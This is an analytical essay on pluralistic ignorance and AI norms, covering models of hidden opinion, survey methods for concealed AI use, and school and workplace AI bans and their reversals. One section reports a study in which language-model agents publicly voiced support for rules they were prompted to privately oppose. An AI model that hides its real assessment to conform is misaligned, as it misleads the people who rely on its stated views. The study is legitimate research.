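Pluralistic ignorance can arise even if everyone is honest. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model people who can publicly support a new norm (*x* = 1), support the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0). Each chooses whichever gives the highest value of

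*bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*zx*.

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm, *c* is the cost of taking a public position, *y* is the person's own attitude and *z* is what she believes the average attitude to be. The weight *k*₁ measures how much she cares about acting on her own view, and *k*₂ measures how much she cares about fitting in.

After each round, a person's attitude shifts towards what she did and saw others do, and towards the norm that brings the benefit. Her belief about others shifts towards her own attitude and their visible behaviour. If people change their minds without changing what they do, nobody else can notice. Even when the first converts act openly, they are too few to change average behaviour much, so beliefs about others lag behind their actual attitudes.

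A simpler calculation shows how large this lag can become. Suppose the number of officers who support sign-off, out of 100, falls by five a year for ten years, from 90 to 40, and then stays there. Each year, the officers' estimate of that number moves a fifth of the way towards the true one.

| Year | Officers who support sign-off | Officers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 65 | 78 |
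| 10 | 40 | 58 |
| 15 | 40 | 46 |

In year 10, most officers oppose sign-off but believe that most support it, although nobody has lied.

Gavrilets and colleagues also compare tight cultures, which have strict norms and punish deviance, with loose cultures, which tolerate it. They assume that people in tight cultures care more about what others think and people in loose cultures care more about their own convictions. In their simulations, the gap between real and perceived attitudes in loose cultures rises quickly to a high peak and then closes. In tight cultures, the gap is smaller but lasts longer. Preference falsification declines steadily, so the gap can still be large when few people are hiding their real attitudes. A beneficial new norm eventually spreads further in tight cultures, because conformity comes to favour it, while committed supporters of the old norm hold out in loose ones.

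They therefore recommend publicising the benefits of a new norm along with accurate polls in loose cultures, and making dissent safer in tight ones, for example through anonymity or legal protection. They also suggest that a widening gap without any growth in silence could mean the norm is about to flip.

The model offers a plausible mechanism but no evidence that real societies work this way. Gavrilets and colleagues did not estimate its parameters from data, and the contrast between cultures follows largely from the values they chose. The timing is also vague. They suggest that 500 steps could represent 50 to 100 days for recycling but 10 to 40 years for abortion, because people encounter the issue of abortion less often. A warning sign would be of little use to an agency if the flip might follow weeks or decades later.

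### Language models that go along with the group

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents show pluralistic ignorance. Each group of 20 discussed a rule, such as an order to return to the office. The prompts gave 16 agents a private objection to the rule, told them that others seemed to support it, and told them to try to fit in. The other four supported the rule.

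Across eight models and 100 scenarios, 64% to 94% of the objectors sounded neutral or supportive in public. When YS removed both the claim about others' support and the instruction to fit in, the range was still 52% to 92%. A planted message then expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone agreed. Open opposition rose sharply in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models, and never with one of them.

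YS concludes that such simulations may make norms look more stable than they are among people. That may be right, but the study had no matching human groups. The human collapses that YS mentions, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, are famous because they happened, so they don't show how often human norms hold. The scoring also relied on keywords and counted a neutral statement as conformity. More fundamentally, the agents' private opinions were lines in a prompt, and the agents had no jobs or friends to lose.

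Simulations like this can show how a model responds to a particular setup and suggest experiments to try with people. With GPT-4o, for instance, a hint that several others shared the concerns worked much better than an announcement that 80% privately opposed the rule. Researchers could test whether people respond the same way. But the simulations can't show how many people hide their views, or what would make them stop.

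### When a correction fails or strengthens the norm

The effect of a correction depends on which way people were wrong. Publishing the true number would weaken the norm if officers think 80 of their colleagues value sign-off and only 45 do, and strengthen it if they think 45 do and the true number is 80. A correction would presumably also weaken the norm of giving women priority in hiring in the 20 countries where people overestimate support for it, although Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues did not test one there. If officers already guess correctly, the information should change little, as with the Saudi husbands who had not underestimated support.

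People must also believe the correction. *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002) reports that several pilot studies and campus experiments had substantial success in reducing misperceptions about drinking. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) found that new students who discussed pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less months later than students who discussed individual decisions about alcohol. But campaigns don't always work. *A Close Look at Why One Social Norms Campaign Did Not Reduce Student Drinking* examines one that failed. Students who see drunken classmates every weekend may not believe a poster that says most students drink moderately.

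Even a believable correction does little if something else holds people back. Geiger and colleagues (2025) told adults in 11 countries how many people accept that humans contribute to climate change. This made participants slightly more willing to express their views but had limited effects on most other attitudes and behaviour the researchers measured. In Andreoni's baseline groups, the penalty for moving first was enough to hold players back.

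People may also know what others think and still misjudge how they would react. A series of studies in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) found that American Democrats and Republicans expected harsher treatment from their own side for changing their minds than they would have received. Those who expected harsher treatment were more likely to keep quiet. Asking people to reflect on their past loyalty to the party made their expectations more accurate, but they still overestimated the harshness. An officer might likewise learn that 70 colleagues dislike sign-off and still overestimate how angry they would be if she stopped.

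How the officers learn the survey result could also matter. An officer who reads it in a private letter learns what her colleagues think, but not whether they have seen the result too. If the manager instead announces it at a meeting, everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so an officer who wants to stop signing has more reason to expect that others will stop too.

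## What do people privately think about AI making decisions?

A manager who wants to announce how many officers support human sign-off has to ask them, and they may not answer honestly. Suppose 80 of the 100 officers praise sign-off at staff meetings, 45 privately believe in it, and the average officer guesses that 75 do. Then at least 35 officers are falsifying their preferences, and the average guess is 30 too high. A researcher can count the 80 by attending the meetings, but to count the 45 they have to get officers to reveal views that some of them hide from their colleagues.

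Researchers have several ways to find out what people privately think, which they have used mostly to study whether people use AI tools. Using a tool is different from giving it the final say, but the same methods could measure opinion about either.

### Asking about oneself and about others

The simplest way to find out is to ask people. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) analysed interviews with staff at a software organisation. Of the 65 respondents in the ten teams that answered the same questions, 55% gave their frequency of AI use one of the two highest scores. The share was 20% in one team (one person out of five) and 71% in another (five out of seven), so two more high scores in the smaller team would have closed most of the gap. Interviews also can't show whether the teams differed in how much they used AI or in how readily they admitted it.

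People often adjust their answers to look good, even in anonymous surveys, a tendency called social desirability bias. Researchers can get around it by asking about other people, because saying that peers do something shameful doesn't make the respondent look bad. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 University of Chicago students about their own AI use and that of other students. About 60% said they used AI, while 90% said the average student did.

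Ling and colleagues think students were hiding their own AI use. They described the result to 98 other undergraduates and asked what could explain it. The answers mostly pointed to shame. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, some students said that admitting to AI use was like admitting they were lazy or couldn't do the work alone. In a 2025 Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas put the true figure at about 90% but acknowledged that the survey could not establish it. Imas had often seen ChatGPT open on students' laptops in class.

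The other explanation is that students overestimate how many of their peers use AI, because they hear people talking about ChatGPT and see it on other people's screens. One respondent suggested that only a small share of students relied on AI for coursework, which led some others to assume that most did. If so, the open laptops are poor evidence for the 90% figure, because seeing them would have led students to overestimate AI use.

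The survey can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Prentice and Miller found that Princeton students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking than the average student, and interpreted this as students misjudging one another. Ling and colleagues interpreted a similar pattern as concealment. The students' 98 explanations don't resolve this, because they are theories about why other students answered as they did.

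Some of the gap between 60% and 90% may not need explaining. If 60% of students used AI, the typical student would be a user, and every respondent could correctly say so. The University of Chicago's account of the study, however, treats the two figures as estimates of the same number. The answers about frequency are better evidence of a mismatch. The largest group of students said they used AI on no more than one day a week, while the median estimate for their peers was four to five days.

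### A list experiment on cheating

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports an early result from a list experiment, the method Bursztyn and colleagues used to check Saudi men's answers. In May 2023, Nguyen and Goto surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam, where students caught cheating fail the course and may be expelled for a second offence.

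One group of 457 students read four harmless statements, such as that they had earned a top mark in a subject or planned to take a summer course. Another group of 467 read the same four and a fifth, which said they had used ChatGPT to cheat on assignments or tests. Students reported only how many statements they agreed with.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Average count with four statements | 1.821 |
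| Average count with five statements | 2.058 |
| Difference | 0.237 |
| Estimated share who had cheated | 23.7% |
| Share who admitted it when asked directly | 9.6% |

Nguyen and Goto assigned students to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share who agreed with the fifth statement. Only the first group answered the direct question, because its members had not already seen the statement about cheating.

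The estimate is rough because students' answers to the harmless statements vary so much. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%, and the interval for the gap between the two methods runs from almost zero to 28 percentage points. Nguyen and Goto say that the list revealed almost three times as many cheaters, but the estimated ratio is about 2.5, and the true ratio could be much lower. The estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. The paper's figures imply that about minus 10% of newly enrolled women had cheated, which is impossible.

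A third group's list included a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. This time the two methods gave similar estimates, with 21.6% from the list and 22.5% from the direct question. Students were evidently more willing to admit planning to cheat than having cheated, perhaps because the university could not punish them for a plan.

List experiments also assume that the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the harmless ones. If one student in ten had cautiously lowered her count by one, the estimate would have fallen by 10 percentage points. Nguyen and Goto tested for this problem and did not find it. A student who agrees with all five statements reveals her answer to the sensitive one, so researchers try to include a harmless statement that most people will reject.

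The benefits agency is too small for this method. With 50 officers in each group, the margin of error would be about 40 points either way if their answers varied as much as the Vietnamese students' did. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 6,700 people.

Researchers can hide people's answers in other ways. For example, each officer could privately toss a coin, say yes if it landed heads, and answer truthfully if it landed tails. If 60% said yes, about 50% would have done so because of the coin. The other 10% would come from the half who answered truthfully, so researchers would estimate that the true answer is yes for 20% of officers. Imas notes that such methods don't work very well when people are reluctant to admit something even to themselves. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that common remedies for social desirability bias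 can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

### Paid guesses and usage records

Researchers can also pay people to guess accurately what others think, as they did with the Saudi husbands. But the payment rewards people for matching the answers others gave, and those answers may be false. If most officers falsely told a survey that they valued sign-off, an officer who knew their real views would look mistaken and miss out on the payment.

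Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025), in *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, registered a trial in Sydney that combines several of these methods. In the first stage, 200 students report their own AI use and views and guess those of their peers, with bonuses for the closest guesses. In the second stage, the researchers tell half of another 300 students how much employers value AI skills. They then use a list experiment and a direct question to measure whether students think it is morally acceptable to use AI secretly in their studies. The registration gives no results. Each half of the second stage has only 75 students per list, so the margin of error for each half's estimate would be about 33 points if answers varied as much as in Vietnam.

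Usage records don't depend on honest answers. The security firm Cyberhaven tracks data movements at hundreds of companies and found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). But an employer's records miss what people do on their own phones, and they show behaviour rather than opinion. An officer who approves every draft within four seconds probably isn't reading the files, but she may still believe that officers should read them.

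### Do people underestimate how much others like AI?

*Pluralistic ignorance* about AI could include misjudging how much others approve of it, as well as how much they use it. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (Journal of Applied Social Psychology, June 2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 261, 247 and 253 participants. People consistently underestimated how positively others felt about AI, and this made them less inclined to adopt it themselves, an effect the paper describes as medium-sized. Their beliefs about how well AI would work for them and how risky it was partly explained the effect.

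The experiments measured intentions, and people don't always do what they intend. The results are also ambiguous in the same way as those from Chicago. If participants exaggerated their own enthusiasm to seem up to date, their guesses about others would look too low even if those guesses were accurate.

People may believe that others use AI more than they themselves do, but like it less. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI communication tools more often than they would themselves. Someone who holds both beliefs has, in Bicchieri's terms, a high empirical expectation of AI use and a low normative one, which would give them a reason to use AI without telling others.

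None of this shows that people underestimate support for giving AI the final say. An officer might like the software's drafts and wrongly think her colleagues dislike them, while they all agree that only a person should refuse a claim.

### Hiding AI use and exaggerating it

Imas expects the gap between students' answers about themselves and about others to reverse in workplaces that encourage AI, because employees there may claim to use it more than they do. Surveys have found that some workers hide their AI use and some exaggerate it.

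Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers and reported in September 2026 that 63% had used AI tools at work. Almost one in ten had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Workers had a reason to hide their AI use, since 63% worried their manager might think AI could do their job. According to Claims Journal, Gloucestershire Police dismissed a staff member for using AI against the force's rules.

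One in ten is probably an underestimate, because it depends on people admitting that they broke a rule. Claims Journal also cites a Microsoft report that put unauthorised AI use at 71%, presumably because its definition included the use of tools that employers had neither approved nor banned.

Other workers exaggerate their AI use or expertise. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of the 1,000 American workers surveyed by Visier, a workforce analytics firm, admitted doing so to colleagues or leaders. Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, said people were more likely to do this if their employer required AI use or if they felt their performance was being judged on it. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported in November that employees were also overstating how much AI had helped them.

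How people misrepresent their use of AI depends on their audience. In a survey by WalkMe, which sells software for getting staff to adopt new technology, 28.4% of Generation Z workers exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5% downplayed it to others, according to Fortune (2025). *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes one person who would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools, and describes a lecturer who would not tell colleagues who were "in love with AI" about a failed experiment with it.

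Exaggeration may be declining, but the evidence conflicts. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in August that employees had largely stopped faking AI expertise, based on a newer WalkMe survey. Visier published its 48% figure the following month. The two firms asked different people different questions, and both sell products to employers who worry about how their staff are coping with new technology.

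Either kind of lie would hide who was making the decisions in the benefits agency. If officers looked down on colleagues who relied on AI, an officer who approved the software's drafts unread might claim to have judged each case herself. If managers rewarded AI use, an officer who still read every file might say she mostly trusted the software. Her colleagues would then think careful checking had declined more than it had.

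### What admitting to AI use costs

People who hide their AI use seem to have good reason. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, ran an experiment in which 961 American knowledge workers evaluated identical work from a colleague who either did or did not disclose using AI. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for high-profile projects if the colleague disclosed using AI. Atlassian also reports that they rated AI users as "10 times lazier", but that ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying ratings.

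The experiment shows that there is a penalty, but not whether workers expect it to be larger than it is, as the Democrats and Republicans in Spelman's studies did. If they do, some of them are hiding their AI use unnecessarily.

Getting caught using AI may hurt a person's reputation more than admitting it. In the research Setionago describes, people who directly compared open and secret AI use thought better of open use. Suppose a worker loses 4 units of reputation if she admits to using AI and 10 if she is found out. If she cares only about her reputation, she will hide her AI use as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. A workplace could therefore encourage honesty by detecting more hidden use or by reducing the reputation workers lose when they admit to using AI.

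The penalty for giving AI the final say could differ from the penalty for using its help. A worker who gets help from AI with a report is still responsible for it, whereas an officer who lets software refuse a claim has given up the decision. To test this, researchers could show people the same refusal letter and vary only whether the officer wrote it herself, approved the software's draft after reading the file, approved the draft unread, or let the software send it unsigned.

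### Approval of AI as a decision-maker

Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked more directly about AI's authority, in a survey of 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant saw a random selection from 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as tutor students, drive cars or make independent decisions about human life and death. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each outcome was, and how positively they felt about it overall. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes the results.

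Both the public and the experts felt positive about AI making medical diagnoses, and they generally approved of other supportive systems, such as health monitors and city-planning tools. Systems that made political decisions independently or determined warfare formed a separate cluster in the ratings, and the public was much more likely than the experts to see these as a severe threat. Experts gave perceived benefits about three times as much weight as risks in their overall judgements, while the public gave risks much more weight than the experts did.

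These results suggest that people distinguish between AI that helps and AI that rules, but they don't show exactly where that distinction lies. For example, a statement that AI carries out diagnoses doesn't specify whether a doctor must confirm them before treatment. Someone who approves of it might want AI to advise doctors, to make decisions that a doctor must confirm, or to decide alone.

The wording probably affects the answers too. "Independent decisions about human life and death" sounds alarming, but the phrase also covers software that chooses which emergency call gets the next ambulance, which some people might accept. Participants also judged each scenario quickly, with little detail about how the system would work. A better question would include what happens if the AI is wrong and whether a person could overrule it in time.

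Brauner and colleagues collected most of their data in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, so opinions may have changed since. Growing use of AI does not by itself show that people have become more willing to give it authority. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares surveys from late 2022 with later ones in 17 countries. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, while trust in AI fell and worry about it increased.

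Participants in the German survey also reported only their own views, not how many other people they thought would accept an AI system's decision, so the survey can't show whether the public misjudges support for AI authority. Ling and colleagues asked about other people, and the Sydney trial includes guesses about peers' moral attitudes, but both concern the use of AI rather than its authority.

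### Measuring hidden views about the final say

The methods researchers have used to study AI use could also measure opinion about authority, as long as the questions distinguish between the two. The table shows how a ministry might adapt these methods for its benefits officers.

| Method | Using the software | Giving it the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Do you use the software's drafts? | Should the software be able to refuse a claim without an officer's approval? |
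| Question about peers | How many officers in 100 use its drafts? | How many officers in 100 think it should be able to? |
| Extra statement in a list experiment | I use the software's drafts. | The software should be able to refuse a claim without an officer's approval. |
| Usage records | How often officers open a draft | How often refusals go out unsigned |

The ministry could pay officers for accurate guesses in the second row, using the list experiment's estimate as the correct answer. This would avoid rewarding officers for predicting what their colleagues pretended to think, but it would work only if the list experiment was large enough to give a precise estimate.

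Suppose that in a ministry with 7,000 officers, 20% openly said the software should be able to refuse claims alone, but the estimate from the list experiment was 50%. Suppose also that officers guessed, on average, that 15% of their colleagues held this view. Many officers would be hiding their support for delegation, and most would not know how many colleagues shared it. Publishing the 50% figure could put human sign-off at risk.

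If the direct question and the list experiment both gave 20% and the average guess was 45%, officers would be honest about their own views but overestimate how many colleagues wanted to give up sign-off. Some might be preparing to give it up themselves because they thought nearly half the ministry wanted to. Publishing the true figure would then give them a reason to keep signing.

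## What do the reversals of school and workplace AI bans show?

Many schools and large employers banned chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then dropped the bans. These reversals only superficially resemble the abrupt collapse that threshold models describe. The two largest American school districts restricted AI again in September 2026, and judging by the dates, most of the sharp changes seem to have followed a decision by whoever was in charge.

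### New York and Los Angeles

Los Angeles's school district banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City's blocked it the following month. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Klein (2023), in *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools*, reported that some experts thought it would be a huge mistake for other districts to follow.

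New York's school ban on ChatGPT covered only the district's own devices and networks, so students could still use it on their phones. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, published in May 2023, David Banks, then the schools chancellor, explained that ChatGPT had been added to a list of restricted sites that included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that schools could request access. He also said the district would now encourage teachers and students to explore the technology. The block had lasted less than five months. Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that the district announced an AI Policy Lab that October.

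Detailed rules took much longer. In March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) published draft guidance on AI that left most student use to the judgement of individual teachers, and invited comments for 45 days. Parents and advocates took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall to ask for a two-year moratorium, according to Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. In a June letter quoted by ArcaMax, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft guidance had "missed the mark".

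On 2 September, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students up to eighth grade (about age 13). It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of those in the city's public schools, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may run five pilot programmes for at most 50,000 students, most of whom would use the tools for well under an hour a week. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

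Los Angeles went further on the same day and blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. The decision surprised the school board as well as parents, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

The federal government, by contrast, had been encouraging schools to use AI. President Trump's order of 23 April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), set up a task force and a national student competition, and directed agencies to favour AI in grants for training teachers. It did not require any school district to allow AI.

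### China's classrooms

China's schools show how widely a government can spread AI teaching by ordering it. Since September 2025, the city of Beijing has required every primary and secondary school to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. *Beijing semester kicks off with a scientific focus* (Yang, 2025) reports that the rule covers more than 1,400 schools and about 1.83 million students. Guangdong province asks for at least six hours a year in grades 1 to 4 and ten in grades 5 to 9, according to *China's approach to AI Education in Schools* (Australian Department of Education, 2025).

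Schools can teach children about AI while restricting their use of it. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (May 2025) called for schools to prohibit primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own. Practice may be looser, since Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) quotes a sixth-grader at a primary school in Shenyang who checks her maths with the chatbot Doubao, though perhaps with an adult's help.

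The pressure to learn AI is growing. On 30 November 2026, China's state news agency reported that AI literacy would become part of student evaluation nationwide (*China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment*, 2026). An education official warned schools not to turn it into another exam subject.

### From bans to appraisals at work

Samsung Electronics restricted chatbots after engineers uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. In a memo of 1 May 2023, the company explained that data sent to such services sits on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete (The Japan Times, 2023). In an internal survey the month before, 65% of respondents had called the services a security risk. Employees who misused them could lose their jobs (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). But the company described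 the restriction as temporary while it worked to create a "secure environment" (IBTimes UK, *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns*).

Three years later, Samsung changed course. On 9 June 2026, its 67 South Korean affiliates began adopting AI in all their work on the instructions of the chairman, Lee Jae-yong (조, 2026, *이재용 "조직 송두리째 바꿔라"… 삼성 AI 전면 도입*). From 12 June, the division that makes its appliances officially allowed staff to use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. According to *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026), the company wanted to stop relying solely on its own AI models.

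Large banks made a similar change sooner. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, and Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs imposed limits at about the same time. JPMorgan began giving staff an internal assistant built on outside companies' models in 2024, and Goldman Sachs extended its own assistant to the whole firm in 2025. The banks replaced public chatbots with assistants they could control, rather than deciding that the public ones were safe.

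Some employers then went from allowing AI use to requiring it. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. In November 2025, Meta told employees that, from 2026, their reviews would consider what they achieved with AI.

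### What the Gallup panel adds

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) tracked AI use among more than 30,000 American employees in a panel run by the polling company Gallup. The table shows the results alongside the policy dates. Gallup counts people as frequent users if they use AI at work at least a few times a week.

| Year | Schools | Employers | American employees |
|---|---|---|---|
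| 2023 | New York blocks ChatGPT in January and relents in May | Samsung and several large banks restrict chatbots | Under 10% use AI frequently and about 10% occasionally |
| 2024 | China's education ministry calls for more AI teaching in November | JPMorgan introduces an internal assistant | 15% strongly agree that their employer has explained a clear AI strategy |
| 2025 | US order in April; Beijing's lessons begin in September | Shopify memo in April; Meta announces new reviews in November | By mid-year, one in three occasional users is becoming a frequent user |
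| 2026 | New York issues permissive guidance in March; New York and Los Angeles restrict student use in September | Samsung's appliance division allows outside chatbots in June | In the first quarter, over 27% use AI frequently and 21% occasionally, and 26% see a clear strategy |

The share of American employees using AI at least occasionally rose from about 20% to 48%. About half still used it rarely or never after three years in which many employers had gone from forbidding it to encouraging it. These national figures can't show the effect of any one employer's ban, and they don't cover schoolchildren or Samsung's staff in South Korea.

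After 2024, most of the increase in frequent AI use came from people who already used it occasionally. In a cascade, people who had held out should start joining. A worker who goes from using AI twice a month to using it every morning may have found more uses for it without changing her mind about whether it is acceptable.

Managers seem to have a large influence on AI use. By early 2026, the percentage of frequent AI users was in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among staff who managed nobody. Employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after Makridis accounted for demographic differences. Employees were more likely to see a clear strategy where managers gave useful feedback and staff trusted the leadership, which suggests that they were judging by their managers' behaviour as much as by any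 formal policy.

A separate Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found a similar pattern. Among employees whose organisations provided AI tools, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest (Kemp, *AI in the Workplace*). Neither comparison proves that managers cause people to use AI. Managers may encourage it mainly where it is useful, and employees who use it every day are more likely to have noticed their company's strategy.

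Kemp also reports that 43% of non-users in these organisations said they were ethically opposed to using AI. Some may be following a moral rule in Bicchieri's sense, but the survey had no question about what they would do if everyone around them used it.

### Four explanations for the reversals

The bans may have ended because enthusiasts won others over, hidden use made the bans pointless, leaders ordered it, or the products improved. These explanations are compatible, but each predicts something the others don't.

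| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A committed minority of users | Use spreads outward from the same few enthusiasts, before the rule changes |
| Hidden use | Use stays high during the ban, and the ban ends soonest where enforcement is hardest |
| Orders from above | Behaviour changes on the date of an order, and changes back when a new leader reverses it |
| Better or safer products | The ban ends once a product fixes the problem that led to it, while unsafe products stay blocked |

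Safer products explain much of what the companies did. Samsung and the banks worried about confidential data, and they eventually chose business products or internal assistants over public chatbots. But an order from the chairman fits the timing at Samsung better. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version that promised not to train models on customers' data, in August 2023. Samsung could have adopted it almost three years before it did. Its appliance division allowed three outside products within days of the chairman demanding change.

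Product quality explains the schools' reversals less well. New York City welcomed ChatGPT in May 2023 and restricted student use in 2026, when AI systems made far fewer mistakes. The city's objections were about children's development, which a more capable chatbot might harm more because it leaves a student less to do.

The timing of the schools' reversals fits well with the explanation that senior officials ordered them. One chancellor ended New York's first ban, and a different chancellor under a new mayor imposed the second. In Los Angeles, the change came so suddenly that parents who had come to a meeting to demand restrictions had to rewrite their speeches to thank the district. The federal order of 2025 explains little, since it came almost two years after New York's first reversal and did not prevent the second.

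The date of an order doesn't show why it was given. The chancellor's May 2023 essay mentioned talks with technology companies, students' future jobs, and teachers who were already using generative AI. Teachers at a middle school in Queens, for example, were trying it for lesson plans and grading. These teachers could have been a committed minority, but the essay doesn't show that they would have continued if the district had objected, and schools could get permission anyway.

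Hidden use is the hardest explanation to test, because officials may not want to admit that people ignored their rules. Surveys suggest that many students and some workers do hide their AI use. But if hidden use had made New York's first ban unworkable, it should have been an even stronger reason not to impose another in 2026, when chatbots were far more common. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) also reports that city officials admitted they had little data on how much AI schools were using, so they could hardly have based either decision on measurements showing that enforcement had failed.

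The clearest example of a committed minority is the campaign for restriction. Its petition had about one signature for every 400 students in the system, yet the campaign won over more than half the council and got much of what it wanted. The campaign is a poor guide to critical mass because the mayor could change the rule for everyone, so it did not need to convert other parents one at a time, as the confederates in the face-naming experiment had to convert players. Wider opinion also contributed to its success. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026) describes a national backlash against classroom technology.

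In these cases, orders from leadership best explain when the rules changed, and safer products explain why companies felt able to change them. Better evidence would come from a school district that lifted its AI block in randomly chosen schools first and recorded usage before and after. Researchers would also need to study organisations whose bans lasted, which get less news coverage than reversals.

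### Restrictions that came back

Some university instructors have gone back to supervised, handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of the blue booklets used for these exams had risen by about 80% at the University of California, Berkeley, over two academic years. The accountancy body ACCA said it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because AI had made cheating too hard to police. These changes keep students from using AI during exams, on the assumption that they will use it elsewhere.

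The new school restrictions are partial too, and they have critics on both sides. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that poorer children would suffer because richer ones would learn to use AI at home. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that wants tighter limits, objected that the screen-time caps for older children were only recommendations and that the pilots would make high-school students guinea pigs.

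Suppliers can make restrictions harder to keep. New York is switching off the AI features in about 38 products its schools already use. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that Google announced in November 2026 that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and that Los Angeles was reviewing its response. If a district accepts such terms, its recorded AI use will rise even if no teacher or parent has become more supportive of AI.

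### What happened to the final say

Several authorities have allowed people to use AI while reserving decisions for humans, and others have restricted both.

| Policy | Using AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| New York guidance, March 2026 | Teachers decide on most student use | Qualified people decide on placement, discipline, promotion and graduation |
| New York rules, September 2026 | No student use up to eighth grade, with exceptions; limited use in high school | AI barred from grading and other decisions about students |
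| Chinese guide, May 2025 | Limits vary by age; teachers may use it widely | AI output may inform an assessment but not directly settle it |
| Utah law, 2026 | Strict limits on screen time | AI barred from grading and high-stakes decisions about learning |

New York provides the best evidence that rules about who may use AI can change while rules about what AI may decide stay the same. Between March and September 2026, the city went from leaving most student use to teachers' discretion to forbidding it for two-thirds of students, but it kept humans in charge of decisions about students throughout. In March, the district listed such decisions among the things AI would never be allowed to do, according to the local news site BK Reader. In September, New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* repeated that AI does not replace professional judgement.

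The rule on grading even became stricter than the practice it replaced. In 2023, the chancellor praised the Queens teachers who were grading papers with AI as a good example. The rule now prohibits teachers from doing this, at least formally.

Written rules can't show whether a person or the software decides in practice. Under the Chinese guide, software may grade homework and write diagnostic reports, but teachers should avoid evaluating students directly with AI-generated content. A teacher with 50 essays and a plausible mark suggested by the software for each could follow the wording by glancing at every mark before entering it, much as a benefits officer can approve refusals without reading them.

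The school and workplace bans are a weak analogy for the norm of human authority. New York's first ban lasted less than five months, so teachers had little time to form habits or to expect one another to comply. Managers and officials imposed most of the bans and could lift them at will, which made the bans more like laws than social norms. The bans also mainly concerned the use of a tool. When Samsung let staff use Claude, it dropped a rule about where data could go, and nobody had to give up authority over a decision.

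An older norm could therefore be much harder to end. Teachers have judged students' work for centuries, and parents, colleagues and courts all expect them to. If this norm did end, it could also be harder to restore. New York brought back its restrictions by changing a policy and some software settings, but similar changes would not restore the skills of teachers who had stopped marking years earlier.

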